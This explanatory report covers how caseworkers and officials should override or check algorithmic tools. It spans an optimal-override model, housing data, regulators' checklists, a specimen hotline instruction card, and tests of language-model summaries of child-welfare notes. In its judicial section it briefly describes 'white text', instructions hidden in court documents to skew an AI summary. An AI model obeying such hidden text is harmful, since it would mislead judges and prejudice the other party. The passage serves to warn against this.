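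- **Two cases left.** Using the override now means giving up the 5 it would be worth in the last case, so the threshold is 5. The chance that a gain exceeds 5 is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, and gains that exceed it do so by 10 on average. Before this case arrives, the override is therefore worth 5 + 0.5 × 0.61 × 10, or about 8.0.
- **Three cases left.** Using the override now means giving up that 8.0, so 8.0 is the threshold.

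| Cases left | Threshold | Chance of using the override on this case |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 | 22% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 30% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |

A household that would gain 7 gets the place if two cases are left, but not if three are. Lowering the threshold as fewer cases remain is the best way to use a fixed number of overrides, but it would be hard to explain to a household that was refused because its case came up too early.

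The paper's main theorem, an invariance result, shows that for a given number of cases and overrides, and a given chance that an override would help, how often the caseworker overrides depends only on the shape of the distribution of benefits. If every gain were ten times as large, the thresholds would be 80, 50 and 0, but the percentages in the last column would stay the same. Adding the same amount to every household's benefit changes nothing either. The shape matters because if a few cases offer enormous gains, it is better to wait for them. In simulations with two cases, one override and the same average benefit, the caseworker used the override on the first case about 32% of the time when benefits varied moderately, and about 20% when they varied much more.

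The theorem gives another reason not to judge an office by its override rate. Two offices could override equally often even if one office's overrides did ten times as much good as the other's.

The model assumes that the caseworker knows exactly how much an override would gain. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that a caseworker with only a rough idea could apply a threshold to the expected gain, but they have not worked out that case. The model also fits some overrides better than others. A hotline worker who closes a report against the tool's advice frees up a visit, so such overrides may not need rationing. An agency with no real shortage shouldn't impose a quota just because there is an optimal way to use one.

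### Housing overrides in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which offered more support and was scarcer. They had no algorithm or written formula for priorities at the time, so the researchers fitted a simple decision tree to 34 facts about each household, treated its predictions as the usual practice, and counted any other placement as an override. By this measure, caseworkers overrode the usual practice in 21.3% of cases.

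Caseworkers overrode the tree more readily when space opened up. The odds that a caseworker would deny transitional housing to someone the tree would have placed there were about 5% lower for each additional household that had left transitional housing in the previous week, and about 3% higher for each additional departure from emergency shelter. The model predicts this, since an override into transitional housing has less of a downside when places are open. But almost any theory in which caseworkers respond to shortages would predict the same.

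The timing of overrides is harder to interpret. The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and they were also higher in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, than in most other months. Caseworkers with a weekly or yearly limit on overrides might use them early if waiting rarely brought a much better case. Or households that had waited over the weekend might have had more unusual needs. The researchers found no evidence that caseworkers responded more strongly to remaining space as the fiscal year went on, so they treat the calendar patterns as only descriptive.

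Some of the apparent overrides may be errors in the decision tree's predictions. More flexible models of the usual practice gave somewhat lower override rates, down to 18.8%, and it is not known how many of the remaining departures were deliberate. The households that caseworkers moved up to transitional housing had larger estimated benefits than randomly chosen households with the same prediction, and were less vulnerable. That fits the model's assumption that caseworkers override to help those who would benefit most, even though this somewhat disadvantages those in greatest need.

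### What no threshold captures

The tree's 34 facts included race, gender and disability. If caseworkers had usually treated Black and white households differently, the tree could have learned that as the usual practice, and a caseworker who treated them the same would have counted as overriding it. Officials can make a similar mistake when choosing their own reasons to override a tool. A family's ethnicity might pass the double-counting test, because many tools leave it out and it may be statistically related to the outcome. Discrimination law can still forbid the official to use it, even if it would improve the prediction.

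Legal rights and duties can also make the probability irrelevant. If the teacher had reported abuse in Pennsylvania, the county would have had to investigate even at a risk of 6.7%. In Australia, a Robodebt officer who was 95% sure that someone had been overpaid still had no legal basis for a debt calculated only from average income, even if raising the debt was expected to do less harm than not raising it.

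The duty in *British Oxygen* to listen to the person affected doesn't fit the calculation either, because it doesn't depend on an estimate of whether listening will improve the decision. Under the calculation, a hearing is worth holding only if the likely improvement justifies the time, so an official who feels certain would never need to hold one. But the person may know something that the official hasn't thought to ask about and the tool doesn't take into account, and the official can't put a probability on that beforehand.

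## What would a standard for responsible use contain?

A hotline worker needs a threshold for how strong a reason for overriding the tool has to be. The worker also needs time to look for such a reason, someone to tell about a faulty record, and an employer who won't punish an honest mistake. A standard for responsible use would cover all of these. Most of its parts already exist, many of them in two recent documents.

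In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, published a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It gives the managers who arrange an institution's oversight about forty items for judging how mature that oversight is, and isn't designed as a formal test of compliance. Some items apply to any tool whose recommendations may affect people, and others only where staff can disregard an output or suspend the tool. The only grounds the checklist gives for overriding are that a result is "erroneous, biased, or inappropriate". "Inappropriate" is also the test that the Home Office gives its immigration staff.

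*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes UK data protection law as of January 1, 2026, five weeks before new rules on automated decisions took full effect. The London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) recommends the report to information governance leads, service managers and legal teams on a web page also titled *Humans in the Lead*. One of its examples is an officer who reviews a tool's outputs and corrects the errors. Shoosmiths advises such officers to consider whether the outputs count as solely automated decisions and whether they use sensitive data. The report also concludes that councils probably have a duty to train reviewers and check the quality of their work, but it gives no grounds for overriding a tool.

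### What the official owes and what the agency owes

*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the strategic decision-maker who introduces a tool from the practical decision-maker who oversees its recommendations. A standard needs the same division, because officials can't give themselves time, training or authority that the agency hasn't provided. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest, attending 55 meetings and interviewing 20 people. They similarly found that tools could support caseworkers' discretion if the agency's processes, such as staffing, training and rules, supported it too.

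LOTI's *Humans in the Loop*, a 2025 article about council officers who check AI systems, warns that nobody can hold such officers to any expectations if their role has no defined limits. Organizations that answered the Dutch regulator's consultation had a related worry. According to the *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst*, several asked how to keep responsibility for the whole process from landing on the reviewer. A standard could do this by making each of the official's duties depend on one of the agency's:

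| The official must | But only if the agency has |
|---|---|
| Check the facts behind a recommendation | Allowed enough time and listed the tool's inputs |
| Follow the stated grounds for overriding | Written them down and given the official power to act on them |
| Record a reason | Provided a form that is equally short for accepting and rejecting |
| Report a suspected fault in the tool | Named someone who can suspend the tool and has to reply |

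Officials could abuse this arrangement by claiming afterwards that they never had time to review a case. The screen should therefore let them mark a case "not reviewed" when they make the decision. This gives officials an honest way to record that they didn't review it, and lets the agency learn how many of its decisions nobody is checking. Officials remain responsible for a false record if they report a review that didn't happen.

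### The tool's purpose and its known limits

*The agency must state what the tool may be used for and where it is known to fail.*

The EDPS asks institutions to train users on a system's capabilities, limits and possible failures before they start using it. Much of this information has to come from the vendor. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the checklist, advises buyers to get a description of the tool's intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and known failure modes. A written purpose would also have helped the child-welfare agency that turned an assessment of children's needs into a formula for paying foster parents, because its managers would at least have had to change the document before using the assessment that way.

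Agencies may be reluctant to list a tool's known weaknesses, because the list would be useful to anyone who wants to sue them. But keeping quiet about a weakness is risky too. Canada's prison service lost *Ewert* after it had known about doubts over its risk tools for years without investigating them. The list will be incomplete when officials start using the tool, so the agency should date it and add to it as they report problems.

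### Who may override

*The agency must name the people who may depart from each kind of recommendation.*

The EDPS wants the task descriptions of the staff concerned to include the power to override. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025), which data protection authorities from around the world adopted, adds that reviewers should know whether they are checking a decision the system has made, accepting or rejecting a recommendation, or using the output as one input among many. Most of the decisions Allegheny's screeners make are of the last kind.

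Official permission to override a tool is useless if the software doesn't allow corrections. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes a manager who receives an alert about an underperforming employee. The manager sees at once that the system has linked the alert to the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to change it.

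Some agencies will want a supervisor to approve every override, as Allegheny County does when a worker overrides its default to investigate. Two people are more likely to notice a mistake than one. But if only overrides need a second signature, a busy worker has a reason to agree with the tool. EDPS avoids this by asking for a second, independent reviewer whenever a decision has legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, whether or not the first reviewer agreed with the system. It also asks for a documented way to break a tie.

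### When an official must, may and may not override

*The agency must write down the grounds for overriding, and the official must follow them.*

The Dutch draft comes close to requiring this. Its questions for organizations include on what basis reviewers should go against the algorithm, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests that an organization may provide guidelines for cases in which "correcting the algorithm is necessary". The draft leaves the guidelines themselves to the organization. The list of grounds in US federal probation policy is still the nearest thing to a finished example. A list that would suit most tools might look like this:

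- An official *must* set a recommendation aside if the law requires a different outcome, if the case is outside the tool's permitted purpose, or if the recommendation depends on a record that the official knows is wrong. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the examples of a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary amount look like fraud, and an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. After correcting the facts, the official may still reach the result that the tool recommended.
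- An official *may* override because of a reliable fact that the tool hasn't used, if the fact is strong enough to move the case across the agency's threshold. This ground is optional because careful officials will sometimes disagree about how reliable a fact is.
- An official *may not* override because of a characteristic that discrimination law protects, a fact the tool has already counted, fear of blame, or the agency's convenience. The Dutch draft illustrates convenience with an insurance intermediary that tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favor too often.

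No list will include every good reason to override the tool, and an official who follows this one rigidly could ignore something important. The agency should allow unlisted reasons if a second person agrees. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that human judgment is sometimes "nothing more than a feeling", which is hard to defend against a precise score. A worker with a bad feeling about a family should make another phone call or ask a colleague, and override only if that turns up a reason, listed or not. The agency can review the unlisted reasons every few months and add the best ones to the list.

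### The same record for accepting and rejecting

*The official must record the main reason for each decision, whether or not it follows the recommendation.*

Most existing documents put more emphasis on recording when reviewers reject a system's output than when they accept it. The Global Privacy Assembly wants reviewers to document their decisions "particularly" when they reject the system's. *Human review*, a page of the audit toolkit from the ICO, the UK regulator, tells organizations to log overrides and the reasons for them. It also tells them to log reviewers' decisions more generally, but its example is challenges and overrides. The Dutch draft is the most balanced, since it expects trained reviewers to be able to justify both accepting and rejecting an output. The Home Office asks its caseworkers for reasons only when they reject a recommendation. DLA Piper warns that in a busy office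 this kind of imbalance can quietly turn a tool that supports decisions into one that makes them.

Explaining acceptances as well as overrides would take little extra time. In an office that receives 1,000 recommendations a year and overrides 50, a one-minute explanation for every decision takes about 17 hours a year, compared with 50 minutes for the overrides alone. A more serious problem is that staff will paste in the same sentence each time, so the form should ask for a specific fact from the file instead of an opinion about the score. EDPS suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, and an auditor could check whether the fact is in the file.

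### Enough time and information

*The agency must give officials enough time and information to check each recommendation that it asks them to review.*

The EDPS asks for a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during review, and breaks after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. It doesn't suggest a number for the maximum, and the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, says that no single amount of time suits every decision. The regulator advises organizations to test a tool with its reviewers before launch to find out how long they need. If the test shows that a careful review takes 12 minutes on average, and staff have six hours a day for reviewing, a quota of 30 cases would use up every minute, so each hard case would take time from the next one. A quota of 24 would leave 72 minutes for the hard cases.

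For information, the Global Privacy Assembly lists the system's logic, the nature of its training data, colleagues to consult and, where appropriate, a chance to ask the affected person questions. A hotline worker mostly needs the list of the tool's inputs, to avoid counting a fact the tool has already counted.

An agency that bought a tool to save time may have a good reason to review fewer cases, but not to review all of them badly. The Global Privacy Assembly accepts that reviewing every decision individually is sometimes impracticable, and suggests that organizations then analyze samples of decisions. UK law now lets organizations automate most significant decisions if they provide four safeguards, and Shoosmiths observes that councils will have less legal incentive to keep a person in every decision. But if an official only pretends to review a case, the person affected may get neither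 a real review nor the safeguards.

### Training, and tests with planted errors

*The agency must train officials on the tool's real failures and test whether they notice new ones.*

EDPS asks for exercises based on known failure cases and for regular "anomaly injections", with a record of how accurately and quickly staff respond. It allows these tests only if they don't affect individuals or make staff perform worse. The UK and Dutch regulators and the Global Privacy Assembly suggest similar tests, which they call "mystery shopping" or "secret shopping". EDPS also wants institutions to occasionally test how staff decide without the system, which would show whether staff are losing the skill needed to question it.

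Staff may feel that their employer is using such tests to trick them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly, and says the effect depends partly on how the organization explains the monitoring. An agency could announce that it runs the tests and report results for teams instead of individuals, at least at first.

The tests in these documents plant only wrong outputs, so an official who rejected everything would get a perfect score. If ten of the 20 planted recommendations were instead sound but looked odd, an official who rejected or accepted all 20 would get only ten right.

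### Protection for honest overrides

*The agency must not punish an official for an override that had an honest, recorded reason and followed the stated grounds, even if it turned out badly.*

The Global Privacy Assembly says that organizations should evaluate reviewers on whether they did their task diligently, not on the outcome, and that the organization always remains accountable for the final decision. The Dutch draft gives an example of what can happen without such protection. A Polish job counselor told researchers that a trainer who had helped design the country's profiling tool had warned staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also lists fear of the consequences among the reasons people don't use their authority to override.

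This protection could also shelter careless officials, who would only need to write down something plausible. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that reviewers should not be punished for a mistake but may still face consequences for incorrect decisions, and it doesn't explain how to distinguish the two. One way is to hide the outcome from whoever judges the decision. If a child is harmed after a worker closes a report, the agency could mix that file with nine similar ones in which nothing happened, and ask an experienced reviewer which of the ten decisions were careless. If the reviewer doesn't pick out the worker's decision, the agency has little basis for discipline.

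An agency should protect officials who accept a tool's recommendation for good reasons in the same way as those who override it for good reasons. Otherwise, officials will feel safer overriding. The agency can only make promises about its own actions, because a prosecutor or a court may take a different view.

### Reporting a fault and stopping the tool

*The official must report a suspected fault in the tool, and the agency must name someone who can suspend it and has to answer the report.*

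The EDPS goes further and asks for a formal "stop-the-line" mechanism, a phrase from car factories where any worker could stop the assembly line. It would let operators halt the entire system if they suspect a systemic problem, without risk of reprisal. After a halt, the EDPS says, the institution should look for the root cause instead of a scapegoat.

If one junior official could switch off a system that thousands of benefit payments depend on, a mistaken halt could delay more payments than the fault itself would have affected. The agency could instead let any official immediately stop relying on the tool for cases with the suspected fault, and give a named manager one working day to decide whether to suspend it for everyone. If three officials independently reported the same fault, suspension could be automatic until the manager decided otherwise.

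A manager will hesitate to suspend a tool if there is nothing to replace it. The ICO therefore suggests preparing a fallback, such as a return to manual processing, and agreeing how long the fallback can run while developers repair the tool. UK border staff who used the Helios tool did not even have a proper way to report mistakes.

### Results for different groups

*The agency must compare overrides and their outcomes across groups of people and investigate any unexplained differences.*

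The Global Privacy Assembly asks organizations to look for patterns in the outputs that reviewers reject, and in the wrong decisions that remain after review. The EDPS wants management to see regular figures on override frequency and error detection. Neither specifically asks for figures by ethnicity, sex or disability, but English law suggests that public bodies should collect them. Shoosmiths cites a 2020 case about police use of facial recognition in South Wales, in which the manufacturer wouldn't release the details needed to test its software for bias. The Court of Appeal held that commercial secrecy might be understandable but didn't enable the police to meet their duty to consider equality, which they could not delegate.

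Privacy is an obstacle to comparing groups, because an agency has to hold sensitive data about the people in them, and EDPS wants the interface to hide sensitive data that reviewers don't need. An agency can do both if it keeps the data off the official's screen and lets only the staff who do the monitoring use it.

With few cases, override rates vary by chance, even for a whole team and more so for a small group of people within its caseload, so an agency may have to combine several years or offices before a difference means much. For the same reason, individual officials can't be responsible for the comparison. A reviewer who notices that the tool keeps flagging people with little education should report it, but Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns organizations not to make reviewers responsible for overseeing the whole process.

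### Notice and appeal

*The agency must tell people that a tool informed a decision about them, and give them access to someone who can change it.*

The UK's new rules give people a right to human intervention only if no official was meaningfully involved in the first decision. The Australian notice duty is broader. OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), from Australia's privacy regulator, explains what organizations must put in their privacy policies if a computer program makes *or informs* decisions that significantly affect people. But few people read a privacy policy before applying for a benefit, so the decision letter is a better place to mention the tool. Shoosmiths thinks English common law probably already requires public bodies to give reasons, including how the official considered a recommendation.

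British residents may also be able to object to a council's handling of their data. If the council is handling it to carry out a public task, it must stop when they object unless it has compelling grounds to continue. According to Shoosmiths, somebody at the council will therefore have to review how it makes such decisions, though not necessarily the individual case.

Agencies that investigate fraud or abuse will object that notice helps people evade the tool. But they can keep the exact weights secret and, where an early warning would ruin an inquiry, send the notice afterwards. The family in the hotline example could then learn that the county had used police and housing records about them, and correct a record that belonged to someone else.

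A county that learns about its mistakes only from appeals will also hear mostly about needless visits, because a mother can complain about a visit but a seven-year-old won't appeal a decision not to send an investigator. The county could reduce this imbalance by telling the teacher who made the report that it has closed the case, as far as confidentiality allows, and letting her ask for a second opinion.

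### Binding rules or guidance?

Most of the documents above are advice. The EDPS checklist is a self-assessment tool, and the Global Privacy Assembly can only urge organizations to act. The US Federal Trade Commission abstained even from that. Advice is quick to write and easy to revise, but organizations can ignore the parts that are expensive to follow. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

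The agency's duties have the stronger case for being binding, because officials can't use a voluntary guide to make their employer hire more reviewers or set up a way to suspend the tool. The House of Lords passed a bill that would have required public bodies to keep automatic logs and ensure that final decision-makers could challenge a system's output. Shoosmiths reported in January 2026 that the Commons had not taken up the bill and that it was unlikely to progress without government support. A more likely route is the code of practice that the UK regulator, the ICO, has to prepare. The ICO says its draft guidance on automated decisions will inform the code.

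The grounds for overriding a tool are less suited to legislation, because an agency should be able to change them when it finds from its records that one doesn't work. The law could require every agency to have written grounds but let the agency decide what they are. Officials would still have to follow them as they follow other instructions from their employer.

### One standard or one for each tool?

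A general standard could cover everything except a tool's purpose, inputs, threshold and grounds for overriding, which depend on the tool and would fit on a page or two for each one. If every agency wrote its own full standard instead, officials who moved to another agency would needlessly have to learn new rules about reporting faults and recording reasons.

Agencies might still fill the tool's page with vague phrases such as "override where appropriate". The general standard could prevent this by requiring a test in which two supervisors separately read the same 20 files and decide whether the grounds allow an override in each case. If they agreed on 18, compared with about ten if each had tossed a coin, the grounds would be clear enough to use.

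A small council may not have the staff or old case files to develop grounds for every tool it buys, but councils that use the same tool could share the work. In England, a new AI playbook for councils may soon be a suitable place to publish the results. MHCLG Digital's *From engagement to delivery* (2026), a blog post from the ministry responsible for local government, announced funding for the playbook in July. It is meant to help councils assess their progress with AI and learn from one another's examples.

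### A specimen instruction for the hotline

The example below is for the invented county, which treats missing a child in danger as nine times as bad as a needless visit and so investigates when the risk is 10% or more. The example assumes the county has studied its old files and printed a card listing the strength of common facts. Among families with the same score, a reassuring fact has a strength of 6 if it is six times as common in safe families as in unsafe ones. The strength of an alarming fact is how many times as common it is in unsafe families as in safe ones.

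The boy's case shows why the worker needs both kinds of fact. The confirmed departure of a violent partner has a strength of 6, which by itself would reduce a 30% risk to 6.7% and allow the worker to close the report. But the boy has also come to school hungry several times this month, which isn't in the tool's data. If repeated hunger has a strength of 2 and is otherwise unrelated to the partner's departure, the combined strength is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. The risk is then 12.5%, and the worker should send an investigator.

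> **ILLUSTRATION ONLY: the county and figures are invented**
>
> **When to override the family risk score**
>
> The score estimates the risk of serious harm within two years. It uses only the county records on your input list, not what the caller tells you. The screen shows a recommendation to investigate at 10% or above.
>
> 1. **You must investigate,** whatever the score, if the law requires it.
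> 2. **You must set the score aside** if it relies on a record you know is wrong. Decide on the correct facts and report the fault to the duty manager today. The manager will reply within one working day.
> 3. **You may close a report against the recommendation** if you have confirmed a reassuring fact that is not on the input list. Divide its strength by the strength of any alarming fact that is also not on the list. You need at least 3 for a risk of 10–20%, 4 for 21–30%, and 9 for 31–50%. Above 50%, ask a supervisor.
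> 4. **You may investigate against the recommendation** at a risk of 5–9% if you learn an alarming fact that is not on the input list and has a strength of 3 or more. Below 5%, ask a supervisor.
> 5. **You may not override** because of race, religion or another protected characteristic, today's workload, or fear of blame.
> 6. **If your reason is not on the card,** ask a second worker. If you both agree, you may override.
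> 7. **Whether or not you follow the score,** write down the fact that mattered most. If you had no time to check, select "not reviewed".
>
> If you follow this instruction honestly, the county will not discipline you because of how the case turns out.

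## What changes when the tool writes text instead of giving a score?

An official can reject a 30% risk because it is a definite claim, which a page of text often isn't. Suppose the invented county buys a *language model*, a program that generates text, and uses it to summarize families' files for hotline workers. The boy's file contains 120 notes, and the summary fills half a page. It mentions the earlier violence and that the mother "failed to engage with support" in March. According to the original note, she missed two appointments when her shifts changed, and phoned to rebook. The summary leaves out a note from the boy's previous school, where he had been taking food from other children's bags.

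The worker can't override this summary, because it doesn't recommend anything. "Failed to engage" isn't exactly false, but a worker who reads it is more likely to send an investigator than one who reads about the shifts. The omitted school note may matter even more, since it suggests the hunger began long before this month. Without opening the file, the worker has no reason to suspect the note exists.

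Scores also leave things out, but usually the same things for every family, so the county can print a list of what the tool uses. The county can't make such a list for summaries, because a summary may omit a school note for one family and a police report for the next.

When an official writes out the reasons for refusing a benefit, the letter is some evidence that the official thought about the case. A language model can draft equally good reasons for an official who never opened the file. It could probably produce just as persuasive a case for granting the benefit, so a persuasive draft is a poor guide to whether refusal is right.

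Colleagues may rely on case notes for years. NISCC, which regulates social workers in Northern Ireland, has asked them to consider the writer Anastasia Koutsounia's argument that writing notes often prompts the thinking that leads a social worker to act. Someone who only approves a note the tool drafted may skip that thinking, though a tired social worker writing their own notes may not do much of it either. Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education* reports that social workers and employers also worry that AI will alter people's voices in case records. For example, a mother's words "I'm at my wits' end" might become "reports difficulty coping".

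### What officials have to check

On November 20, 2026, the Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), non-statutory guidance for England that mainly addresses local authorities and includes a quick guide for practitioners. The health department's announcement, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), describes tools that transcribe and summarize case notes, search complex case histories and identify gaps in support. Identifying a gap is close to making a recommendation, even if the tool presents it as a summary.

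Isabelle Trowler, the education department's chief social worker, said in the announcement that the guidance keeps practitioners' professional judgment central and that organizations must take responsibility for governing AI's use. A good standard for scores would divide the work between practitioners and their employers in much the same way. But the announcement doesn't cover how much of a case history a worker should read before relying on a summary.

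Judges in England and Wales have a much stricter rule. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on October 9, 2026, allows AI to support judicial decisions but not replace them. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI must not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The main duty, quoted in Rose's (2026) *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, is that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it.

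The statement complements the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's earlier *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which specifies what judges should check the output against. Judges must always read the underlying documents, and should check legal material against authoritative legal sources. The guidance also advises against using AI to find new information that the judge can't verify independently. Using AI as a reminder of material the judge would recognize as correct is more acceptable under the guidance.

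A judge who follows these rules would notice a missing school note, but would lose much of the time that a summary might have saved. The guidance also warns of "white text", instructions hidden in a document for a computer to read. A party could use them to make a summary more favorable. The judge wouldn't see the instructions, but could still notice that the summary doesn't match the visible document.

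*Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026) is a one-page list published by Scotland's social services regulator, the SSSC, and adapted from a Welsh guide. It requires workers to check AI-generated information, and to check recommendations before acting on them. They should report inaccuracies to their manager straight away, and never use AI as their only source of information when supporting people. The last rule gives workers something to check the AI's output against, but they could easily follow it without finding the omission. A worker who reads the boy's summary and then talks to his mother has used two sources and may still not hear about the previous school.

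The UK's benefits department, DWP, gives its staff a vaguer duty. Its *Artificial intelligence security policy* requires users to check the accuracy, reliability and credibility of AI output "to the best of their ability", but doesn't name a source to check it against. Someone with two minutes per letter might meet this duty by reading the draft carefully, which would catch a contradiction but not a plausible false statement.

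Guidance for schools partly avoids the problem by limiting what staff may use AI for. Schools Week reports that staff may use AI to summarize meetings if they check the summaries before sharing them, but shouldn't use it for messages that involve "concern, reassurance or a sensitive context". A teacher can usually tell whether a message is sensitive before writing it, so this limit is easier to follow than a general duty to be careful.

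### A language model reads child-welfare notes

Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested a language model on notes from a large Canadian child-welfare agency. The agency worried that it stayed involved with some families too long, and wanted to know whether software could track their progress. Its caseworkers agree with each family on a plan that lists activities such as learning to control anger. They then write a note about every visit, call or email.

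The researchers selected 100 closed cases, 25 from each quarter of the range of case lengths, containing about 6,000 notes. They used Llama 3.1, a small model that can run on an agency's own computers, which keeps sensitive data off the internet. The model summarized each note, then used the summary to answer whether the family was completing or working on a planned activity. One researcher also read every note and answered the same yes-or-no question, consulting two co-authors at the agency about unclear notes.

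| Length of case | Agreement between model and human reader | Cohen's kappa | Irrelevant notes that the model marked as relevant | Relevant notes that the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80% | 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 0.55 | 32% | 14% |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 0.40 | 47% | 15% |
| 388–840 days | 73% | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |

*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two readers agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 if they agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. By this measure, the model did worst in the two groups of longer cases, where a busy worker would most want a summary.

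Omissions are harder to catch than notes wrongly marked as relevant. Suppose a case in the third row has 100 notes, of which 60 are relevant, roughly the share that the study's figures imply. The model would mark 70 notes as relevant, 51 correctly and 19 wrongly, and would miss nine relevant notes. A caseworker who opened all 70 marked notes could find all 19 mistakes but none of the nine omissions, which are among the 30 notes the caseworker had no reason to open.

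Some of the mistakes came from the test's design. The researchers had removed names to protect families, so if a plan required a particular parent to do something, the model accepted a note about anyone doing it. Others came from missing local knowledge. The model did not connect a hospital's acronym or the term "Form 1" with mental health care, although the agency's staff would have. Larger and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to the error rates of the tools agencies are buying now.

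A better model would not remove all the disagreement, because people were sometimes unsure too. One plan had the agency connect separated parents with a family mediator. The caseworker reluctantly mediated instead, which isn't part of the job. The agency's co-authors thought managers might not count the mediation as work on the plan, but they acknowledged that caseworkers often go beyond their duties to build rapport with families.

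Plans also became outdated. In the longest cases, new problems such as a parent's arrest often made the planned activities impossible, and the caseworker dealt with those problems instead. A tool that correctly reported "no progress on the plan" could make a hardworking caseworker look idle, or a family look uncooperative, because it would be judging them against a plan that no longer fit the case.

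Moon and colleagues still think such tools can be useful for pointing workers to information they might otherwise miss, provided that people keep their discretion. The agency's practitioners found this more promising than a model that predicts a single risk score. Reading all the notes in one of the longest cases in the sample would take about two hours at 250 words a minute, since those cases averaged about 124 notes of 241 words each, or roughly 30,000 words.

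### Minutes saved and mistakes caught

According to the government's announcement, a pilot in Swindon's adult social care service cut the average time for writing up an assessment from four hours to an hour and a half. If carefully checking the write-up against the source took another 30 minutes not already counted, the council would still save two hours per assessment. The average length of an assessment conversation also fell, from 90 minutes to 30. Workers may have stopped pausing to take notes, but if they also asked fewer questions, checking the transcript would not show what the person might have answered.

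The announcement gives no figures on errors. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found a similar imbalance when it interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils, with evaluations of transcription tools putting efficiency ahead of outcomes for people. The social workers' views varied widely on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for oversight. Their views on accuracy may be wrong if they rarely compare a draft with its source.

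Such impressions call for caution. The CQC, England's care regulator, warns in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* that AI's mistakes can be hard to spot, sometimes until someone has come to harm, and that staff may lack the training to check outputs. The judiciary's pilots did examine how much human checking AI outputs need, according to Rose, and the lessons helped shape the statement, which requires judges to check everything.

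The Canadian study measured a model's mistakes, and Swindon's published figures measure staff time. Neither measures how many mistakes staff catch. A council could test this with 40 old files and a summary of each. It would remove one important fact from half of the summaries, give all 40 to staff with their usual time and access to the files, and count how often staff noticed the omission. The untouched summaries would show whether staff also "corrected" things that were right.

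### Checking in place of overriding

Much of the standard for scores also suits text, including enough time, training, protection for honest mistakes and a way to report faults. The override criterion suits text less well. An official needs a strong reason to depart from a good score because doing so discards useful information. Changing "failed to engage" to "missed two appointments and rebooked" discards nothing useful, so officials should correct every factual error they find, however small. A standard for text also needs a rule on how far officials should look for errors, which is harder to decide.

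| | When the tool gives a score | When the tool writes text |
|---|---|---|
| What rule does the official need? | When to override | What to check, and against which source |
| What should the tool's screen provide? | A list of inputs | A link from each statement to the record behind it |
| What should the agency measure? | Overrides and how they turn out | Corrections that change the meaning, and omissions found by sampling |
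| What should it plant in tests? | Wrong scores | Invented facts and missing ones |

Links would let the hotline worker compare "failed to engage" with the March note in under a minute. They wouldn't help with the school note, because a fact that isn't in the summary has no link. Someone has to read the file and look for what the summary left out.

Reading a random sample of the notes in a file does little to protect one family, but it is a good way to test the tool. If one note in 120 matters and the summary omits it, a worker who opens 12 notes at random has a 10% chance of finding it. If the county's auditors did the same for 200 files, each with one such omission, they would find about 20 of the omitted notes. That could be enough to show that the tool tends to leave out notes from schools, and the county could then fix the tool or tell workers to open those notes every time.

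For a decision as serious as removing a child from home, somebody should read the whole file, as judges have to. A hotline worker can't do that in a few minutes, so the county could name the records that workers must always open, such as the five most recent notes and any that mention an injury, and leave the rest to the auditors.

An official should record the outcome and the main reason before asking a tool to draft the decision letter. The official can then compare the draft with that record, and the tool is less likely to supply reasons for a decision that nobody has made. The agency should keep the first draft with the final letter so that it can see which changes affected the meaning. Simply counting edits would be misleading, because an official who corrected only punctuation in every letter would seem to be checking thoroughly.

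If the tool drafts a note from a recorded visit, the recording is the best source to check it against, so the agency should keep the recording at least until the worker has checked the draft. Without a recording, the worker should check the note the same day, while the conversation is fresh in memory. When it is safe to show the note to the person whose words it reports, such as a mother, she could check it too, because she is well placed to notice if it has changed what she said.

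### Software that takes the next step

Some tools can send a letter as well as draft it. The judiciary's 2025 guidance defines an *AI agent* as software that uses AI to become aware of its surroundings, process information and take actions to achieve its goals, but it sets no separate duties for using one. The general duty to check information before relying on it still applies, as does the 2026 statement's requirement that a judge approve every output.

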